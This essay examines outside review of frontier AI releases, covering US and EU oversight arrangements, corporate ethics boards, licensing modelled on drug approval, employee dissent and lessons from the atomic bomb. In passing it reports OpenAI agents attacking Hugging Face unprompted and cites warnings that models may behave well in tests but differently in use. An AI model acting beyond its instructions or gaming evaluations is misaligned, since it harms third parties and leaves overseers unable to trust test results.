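A reviewer can be independent of companies but not of politicians. The US government's testing centre for AI, now called CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department, so AI companies neither appoint nor pay its staff, but it has little independence from politicians. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could mute its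 findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both sides may be right, because a reviewer can gain influence by giving up some independence.

The British institute has more money but relies on others for access to models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers while it made sure American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

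### Ethics boards at Google and OpenAI

A company that wants an ethics board has to decide the board's duties, legal form, members, decision-making process, and resources. Schuett and colleagues describe the options for each. The board could advise the directors on strategy, oversee individual releases, or receive warnings from employees. An external board is less exposed to pressure from managers, but it sees mainly what the company shows it. Members of an internal board learn more through their colleagues, but executives can dissolve the board.

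Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a large majority can bias a board towards inaction. A divided board then blocks a release that needs its approval, but lets the release through if the board has to vote to object.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, paying in several years ahead, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's $20 million annual budget. Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and held two official meetings a year. That arrangement is reasonable for occasional advice, but two meetings are too few to examine a frontier model properly.

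Google's external council failed because of a dispute over its membership. In March 2019 the company announced eight members who would meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

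Schuett and colleagues suggest having a separate committee choose a board's first members, which might have prevented this. Google could reasonably have replied that a council without conservatives would leave out much of the public. Whoever its members were, the council would not have been an effective check on releases, because it could only advise and would have met once a quarter.

OpenAI's board of directors had much more power. It controlled the company through a non-profit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors, though it was not an ethics board. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors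 who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to act but could not use it against employees who could take their skills elsewhere. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by not explaining themselves, so employees had only one side's account to judge.

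The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the board lacked the access it needed to review that release. Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic way to object to a product. A board that could delay one model for a month might meet less resistance and use its power more often.

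### How consistently committees judge the same proposal

Research ethics committees are the most established model for binding review. In many countries, researchers need a committee's approval before experimenting on people. Different committees often review the same study, so their decisions can be compared.

In *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (2006), Angell, Sutton and colleagues compared the decisions of three British committees that had independently reviewed the same 18 applications. The committees reached consistent decisions on 11 of them. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.29, but with so few applications the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below 0 to 0.73.

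Green, Lowery and colleagues followed one study through many committees in *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research* (2006). The study only observed medical care, and its designers expected it to qualify for a quick review. They submitted it at 43 hospitals and clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs:

| Committee's response | Sites |
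|---|---|
| Exempted the study from review | 1 |
| Gave it a quick review | 10 |
| Required a full review | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12 percent asked for a change to the procedure or substance of the study.

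The two studies show that the decision on a proposal can depend on who reviews it, and that a committee can spend months on a form without improving the experiment. Disagreement doesn't prove that a committee was wrong, since reasonable people can differ over a hard case. Angell and colleagues picked their applications deliberately, so the rate of disagreement may not be typical. Neither study measured how many people the committees had protected from harm.

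If AI reviewers vary as much as research ethics committees do, a company that can choose its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. American regulators now require most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single committee. This prevents contradictory verdicts and saves time, but it doesn't improve the chosen committee's judgement. For AI, publishing the review criteria and having a second reviewer check a sample of decisions would help more.

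### Outside review of AI at the end of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the US government's system for testing models before release (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

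An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers may see little of how the government assessed their model and have few ways to challenge the result. The public sees even less. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

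Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order rules this out, because it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

In practice the government has had more influence than the order suggests. That June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Commerce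 Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

Companies cannot easily refuse a request from a government that can restrict their exports, particularly after it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in an unrelated dispute. Such requests can work quickly, which is valuable when a model is dangerous. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was unsafe or because they disliked the company.

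Six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

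The auditor conducts a safety review, checking whether a company's controls work as intended, but does not assess whether a release is justified. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Because the company pays the auditor, an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for financial audits and regulators can punish auditors who ignore them.

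Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators should have much better access than an ordinary auditor, but executives still make the release decisions.

| Arrangement | Power | Trigger | Penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing under the June 2026 order | Test a model and help choose its first users | A developer volunteers a model | None | No |
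| White House Accord | Audit a company's controls and report to its board | A company signs | None | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Examine internal models and records | A company invites them | None in law | No |
| California's SB 53 | Require a published safety framework, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents | Very large training runs, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
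| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Require similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Test a model and order a company to reduce its risks, restrict it or withdraw it | General-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

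In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stronger version of its law, which forbade developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped this rule and follows California's approach. The fines in both states are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, compared with up to $300 million in Europe.

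The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Companies don't need its approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a danger itself and intervene. It can do this before launch if it knows enough about the model, and developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will be powerful enough for the stricter duties. A recall after launch can't retrieve weights that have already been published.

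### Licensing models like medicines

American drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug was already on sale in other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey could not have proved this when she first objected, but she could keep the drug off the market because the company had to prove it was safe.

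A licence for AI models would shift the burden of proof in the same way. It would also weaken the argument from competition, at least within one country, since every developer there would have to wait for approval. If the licence required a model's benefits to justify its risks, as drug approval does, it would add the ethical question that the companies' own frameworks mostly leave out.

In June, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that its motives were partly commercial, because such reviews favour large, wealthy companies. That advantage is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it doesn't show that mandatory testing is wrong.

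Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that the drug model fits. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they identify four difficulties:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed composition, but developers retrain models and connect them to new tools.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** Regulators may not know which dangers to test for, let alone how likely they are.
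- **The risks can spread.** A side effect mostly harms the patient who took the drug, whereas a failure of an AI system can harm people who never used it.
- **Many parties are involved.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it into a product, so it is unclear who should hold the licence.

The second and most serious difficulty is that tests can easily miss rare failures. If a drug has a side effect in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. If an AI model does something catastrophic once in 10 million tasks, testers would need about 30 million realistic tasks for the same chance. A reviewer who approved the model after 3,000 clean tests would have learned very little about that danger, but the public might take the licence as proof of safety.

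The other difficulties are easier to deal with. A regulator could require a new review when a change makes a model substantially more capable, and it could license each company for its own part of the work. Drug companies need permission to test a new drug on people as well as to sell it, and an equivalent rule for AI would cover dangerous tests and internal use. Carpenter and Ezell think that experience with other rules and better testing methods could make licensing more workable, and they don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

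The proposals in Washington differ most in who has to act to keep a model off the market. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). That would protect developers from indefinite delay, but an agency too understaffed to meet the deadline would approve models by default.

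Anthropic's own draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from officials who want to punish them. But under a rule like this, Kelsey would have had to prove the danger of thalidomide with evidence that did not yet exist. A licence with a right of appeal to a court would protect companies from abuse without resolving every uncertainty in their favour.

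The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing harm before release. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would let the commerce secretary block a model. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills but object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A licensing law would still need either the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the president has resisted anything that could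 hinder the industry.

### When employees object

Employees have the access that outside reviewers lack, and they can sometimes stop a project without formal power. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

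The protest changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. The change at Google didn't last. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, and Harris and Cho list it among the companies whose AI the Pentagon had agreed to use in classified systems by May 2026. Whether or not others did the work, the employees could still reasonably say they had refused to take part in something they thought was wrong.

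Dissent has worked when the decision-maker needed the dissenters and could still change course. Google competed fiercely for engineers, and OpenAI could not have continued without the 700 employees who threatened to leave in 2023. Axon paused its plan for taser drones after most of its ethics board resigned, because it cared about its reputation and had not yet built the product. The Chicago scientists who signed Szilard's petition had little urgent work left to withhold, and secrecy kept them from appealing to the public.

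The OpenAI case also shows that employees may not favour caution. Their revolt restored a chief executive whom the directors no longer trusted and made later directors less likely to challenge him.

In July 2026 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Amodei gave his essay calling for a slowdown almost the same title, and Altman agreed with him. The letter may have made it easier for executives to support a slowdown publicly. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave the companies a strong reason to slow down apart from the letter. OpenAI's actual pauses also followed incidents, so it is hard to credit the letter with any particular decision.

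An employee who objects alone has much less influence and more to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with directors and regulators. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

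California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who warn the authorities or their superiors of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer from another team who found the same danger would have to rely on more general laws. The act also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. That is understandable when the details could help an attacker, but it leaves employees little recourse if officials ignore the warning.

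Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could receive warnings from employees and take them to the directors. This would help only if employees trusted the board to keep their names secret. Whoever receives a warning also needs the power to act on it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine for a violation, but cannot order a company to hold back a dangerous model.

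## Where the historical cases and AI releases differ

A difference between the atomic bomb and an AI release may undermine one conclusion drawn from comparing them without affecting another. People who worry about AI releases often cite the bomb, and others reply that the two are too different to compare, but neither side has an argument until it states which conclusion the comparison should support.

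### What an analogy has to share

Arguing from analogy means inferring from a case with a known outcome that a second case will turn out the same way. The inference is good if the two cases share whatever produced the outcome, even if they differ in everything else.

A committee asked only how to use a weapon probably won't examine whether to use it. That happened in 1945 because people tend to answer the question in front of them, and the lesson applies to AI releases because a company's safety staff do the same. Another lesson from nuclear history, that inspectors can enforce a ban on a technology by tracking its ingredients, doesn't apply to AI. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), points out that only two isotopes can fuel a bomb, so inspectors know which materials to count and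 how much is dangerous. Nobody can name an amount of computing power that separates safe AI from dangerous AI.

More ambitious conclusions also need more cases. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the attempts to control atomic energy between 1943 and 1951. They admit that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore focus less on how the episode ended than on how officials formed beliefs and reacted to information during it. This gives them more to learn from, although the same few officials made many of the decisions.

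### Forty-three works on nuclear history and AI

The fullest survey of such comparisons is by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that used the nuclear case to draw lessons for governing AI. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough detail, and works that made no recommendations. The remaining 43 fell into four problem areas:

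- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to control it
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and treaties
- safety regulation within one country, often modelled on nuclear power plants

Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Hatz replies that many works applying nuclear history to AI don't depend on a close similarity. Some borrow concepts, such as a proposal that adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country is deterred from trying to dominate the rest by the fear of attacks on its AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to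 lock in American dominance. A third group cites old proposals to show that serious people once considered radical measures.

Hatz is right about the radical proposals, since they only add to the list of options. But borrowed concepts need more similarity than she suggests. Threatening to damage a rival's project deters only if countries can detect the project and damage it in time, and nuclear history can't show that they could. Her review's selection rules also excluded many possible sceptics. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but not of how often it leads them to the right answer.

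Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists, who found the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete" and doubted that anyone could build an AI equivalent of the non-proliferation system. These are strong objections to copying a nuclear institution, but they have much less bearing on whether a company should examine the alternatives before it releases a model.

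### A weapon and a product

Among the critics Hatz cites, Klyman and Piliero (2024) stress in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. The people of Hiroshima gained nothing from the bomb, but customers do benefit from a new model, so a reviewer must also consider what they would lose if its release were refused.

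The best reply is that a reviewer should count only what the new model adds. Suppose 5 million people would use it, and 4.9 million of them would get equally good help from last year's model. Then only 100,000 people lose much if the company waits. The company may also be able to sell access for ordinary uses and withhold the dangerous ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

Nuclear technology, like AI, had both civilian and military uses. Zaidi and Dafoe note that supporters of international control rejected a simple ban because it would have sacrificed the benefits of atomic energy. Officials in the 1940s therefore also had to weigh a technology's dangers against its benefits, but AI already has far more users than atomic energy had then.

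### War and the market

Ord lists some differences himself. He wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons, so he hoped to see less of an arms race. That hope looks weaker now. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Department of Defense's January 2026 strategy describes AI adoption as a race.

AI releases today are not happening during a world war, and that difference still matters to a review. In 1945 more people died with each week of delay, and officials could estimate how many. A company that calls a release urgent should also be able to say who would be harmed by waiting. It may have a good answer, such as hospitals whose software has flaws that the model could find, but lost revenue is not the same kind of reason.

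The cases also differ in who owns the technology. The president controlled the bombs and could stop the attacks with one order. Several of the federation's specialists complained that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures the fact that the US government is not the main builder of advanced AI. Even good advice to a president might therefore have no effect on a release. A government needs legal powers over releases by private companies, but governments already have such powers over privately owned nuclear power plants and aircraft, which they license.

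### One attack and many releases

Saunders expects AI companies to make many high-risk decisions as their models improve, "each time rolling the dice" on whether the latest one is dangerous. The order to bomb Japan covered every later bomb as well as the first, so the bombing was less of a single choice than it seems by comparison. At the production rates Ord gives for shortly after the war, about six uranium bombs and ten to twelve plutonium bombs a year, the order would have meant an attack roughly every three weeks if Japan had fought on and Truman had not intervened. Both cases carry the risk that one approval will cover everything that follows.

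Frequent releases also have an advantage, because reviewers can check their forecasts against a record of past releases, which the committees of 1945 did not have. If a committee gives each of 30 releases a 10 percent chance of serious misuse within a year, it should expect about three to be seriously misused. If nine are, the committee has been too optimistic and should become stricter.

Checking a committee's judgment against the outcomes of past releases works only for harms that are fairly common. If each release carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 releases without one. A committee with an excellent record on ordinary misuse could therefore be badly wrong about the worst outcome.

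Panda adds that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and instead spread gradually, as electricity did. If so, no single release may seem important enough for a full ethical review, even if many releases together change a great deal. Reviews at fixed intervals would help because nobody would have to decide whether a particular release warranted one.

### Predicted and discovered effects

According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in the most advanced models. The atomic bomb's physical effects were easier to predict. In July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, a British report estimated that a uranium bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb reached about 13,000 tons, but it contained several times as much uranium, so Ord considers the estimate very close per kilogram.

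The same report was far less accurate about cost. It estimated $20 million for a plant, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Physicists could predict some of the bomb's effects, but they could not calculate whether it would make Japan surrender or start an arms race with the Soviet Union. The case for using the bomb depended on both, and these effects mattered most to the moral question.

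AI developers are still worse off, because they are also uncertain about what their product can do. Saunders ranks the evidence a developer might offer. The strongest is a mathematical proof that the harm is impossible. The second is a theory good enough for precise estimates, which he thinks nuclear physics could provide and AI probably can't. The third is a safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing, and the fourth is extensive tests that look for danger and find none. The weakest is a general impression that the system is fine. He considers it unacceptable for a developer to suppress one dangerous behaviour without understanding it, because nobody would know how many similar problems remain.

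When the evidence is weak, the estimated benefits of a release should also exceed the estimated harms by a wider margin. Saunders suggests that benefits might have to be ten times the harms before a developer imposes a significant risk on others. If a company estimates the benefits at 11 and the harms at 10, the release is a mistake if the true harms are more than 10 percent above the estimate. If it estimates the harms at 1.1, the true harms could be almost ten times higher and still not outweigh the benefits. This standard is too strict for small or reversible harms because it would block many worthwhile releases, but it is reasonable for catastrophic ones.

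### A system that exceeds its instructions

Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents with nuclear weapons to be easier to manage than accidents with AI, because bombs and power plants are not complex adaptive systems. A bomb stays in the aircraft until the crew drops it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Panda argues that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, came from misperception, poor communication and bad incentives rather than from the bomb itself. A nuclear force includes thousands of people who can misunderstand or exceed their orders. A review of the hardware alone would have missed much of the danger.

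But AI adds a problem those organisations didn't have. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. A bomb works the same way over a desert as over a city, so a successful test is good evidence of how it will work in an attack. A clean test of an AI agent is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release, and the test itself can cause harm. This difference changes a review the most, because reviewers have to start before testing does and can't approve a model just because they trust its users and their purposes.

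### Secrecy and the people at risk

Zaidi and Dafoe also note that AI is more international and public than the bomb, whose secrets were heavily guarded. The petition that Szilard and 69 colleagues signed never reached Truman, whereas more than 1,300 employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress.

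However, public debate about AI doesn't give outsiders evidence about a particular model. Carpenter and Ezell observe that many developers are reluctant to share information about their models and may not document some internal tests in any detail. An outsider who knows the general arguments well may therefore still be unable to judge an upcoming release.

In the 1945 case, secrecy also left Congress knowing almost nothing about the bomb project, yet by one Soviet estimate spies still obtained about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. Saunders concludes that fear of leaks shouldn't excuse anyone from consulting more widely unless they can describe a specific threat. A company that keeps a safety report secret should likewise ask whether the secrecy would keep the information from competitors or only from critics.

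Saunders wants wider consultation partly because an AI catastrophe could affect the whole world. The strike order of July 1945 named four cities, so officials knew roughly who would die. An AI release with a 1 in 57,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause about 140,000 deaths on average, as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed within five months, but nobody can picture the victims of a small probability. Truman stopped the bombing after reports of mass death, whereas a reviewer of an AI model may have only an estimate. Sympathy is less likely to stop anyone when the victims are unknown, so an organised review is more important.

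This contrast has limits, because the bomb also endangered everyone through the arms race that followed, and some of AI's harms fall on particular groups. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, a member of Congress argues that decisions about AI should centre on the communities most vulnerable to it. A review board can include someone from such a community, though nobody can speak for all of humanity.

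### What four writers infer from 1945

Ord treats the history of the atomic bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. He estimates that key AI ideas would reach rivals within two months to two years, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos. A developer that postponed its safety research until just before it built very powerful AI would therefore have almost no time left to do it before rivals caught up.

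He considers the objection that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, since communism attracted many recruits. About 150 people belonged to communist cells at the University of Cambridge alone. He answers that a belief in openness might lead people to leak AI research in the same way. His inference holds despite most of the differences, because it depends only on ideas leaking, and companies probably find leaks harder to prevent than an army does. But two years, the top of his range, would be plenty of time to review a single release.

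Zaidi and Dafoe focus mostly on what happened after the bombing. They find that radical plans for international control won broad support, but that this support could be "tenuous and cynical". By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up any hope it had for such control. They infer that bold proposals for controlling a new technology can get a serious hearing in the right circumstances. In 1945 those circumstances included the recent destruction of two cities at the end of a world war. Among the differences they list is that AI may not produce such a visible disaster before governments try to control it. Their warning that support can fade quickly is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a disaster.

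Saunders imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and looks for principles that would have protected him from a terrible mistake. He began thinking about these principles at OpenAI, when the company was discussing its first safety framework. The initial draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew was at the Critical level, and a senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. He and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company made that promise. His principles are rules for anyone who might be wrong, so they mostly hold even if AI differs from the bomb, and the history serves more to illustrate them than to prove them.

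Posner (2026) draws the most direct parallel in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writing that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew the risks better than anyone but lacked the power to set limits, and that AI engineers are now raising similar alarms. This fits Szilard but is less true of his colleagues. Rotblat thought most of them were content to let others decide, and few of the scientists polled in Chicago opposed all military use of the bomb. AI employees also have more power than those scientists did, since they can object in public and move to a rival company. The parallel supports giving experts an official way to object, but it doesn't show that experts agree with one another or that AI employees are as powerless as the Manhattan Project's scientists were.

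### Pathogens and medicines as closer comparisons

In *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, Posner discusses the atomic bomb but models his proposed remedy on drug regulation. He points out that no federal agency had the authority to set limits on a product like Anthropic's Mythos model.

Medicine and pathogen research each resemble AI in ways that the bomb does not:

| Feature of a frontier AI release | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Pathogen research | New medicine |
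|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users benefit directly | No | No, though vaccines may follow | Yes |
| A company sells it for profit | No | Rarely | Yes |
| It can spread or act without an order | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Rivalry between states drives it | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The organisation that made it also decides on its use | Yes | Partly | No, a regulator must approve it |

Medicine is the closest comparison for AI companies, which also sell useful products and will soon want to sell more. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well towards the regulator, because much of their future profit depends on getting their next products approved. AI companies release models often, so a regulator with similar powers would give them a similar incentive.

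Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, began testing preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers in 1902. He became convinced that manufacturers should bear the burden of proving their products safe. Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act in 1906.

But a comparison with medicine alone would raise expectations of testing too high. Drug regulators already know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. An abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf, whereas a thief can copy an abandoned model and use it. Even in medicine, follow-up is unreliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

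Pathogen research is a better guide to dangers that spread beyond a product's users. A virus can escape during an experiment, infect people who never agreed to take part and spread without anyone directing it. The bird flu dispute of 2011–12 is also an example of reviewers stepping in only after the dangerous virus existed. But virologists rarely have millions of paying customers or investors expecting a return, so a reviewer who relied on this comparison could easily underestimate both the benefits of an AI release and the commercial pressure behind it.

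The bomb is also an important comparison because its developer controlled the decision to use it, which is not true of the other two cases. A drug company has to persuade a regulator that gains nothing from the sale, and a virologist who wants federal money needs an agency's approval. In 1945 the government that had paid for the bomb also appointed the reviewers and decided whether to use it. A chief executive who approves their own company's AI model is in much the same position, as is a defence ministry that wants a new autonomous weapon.
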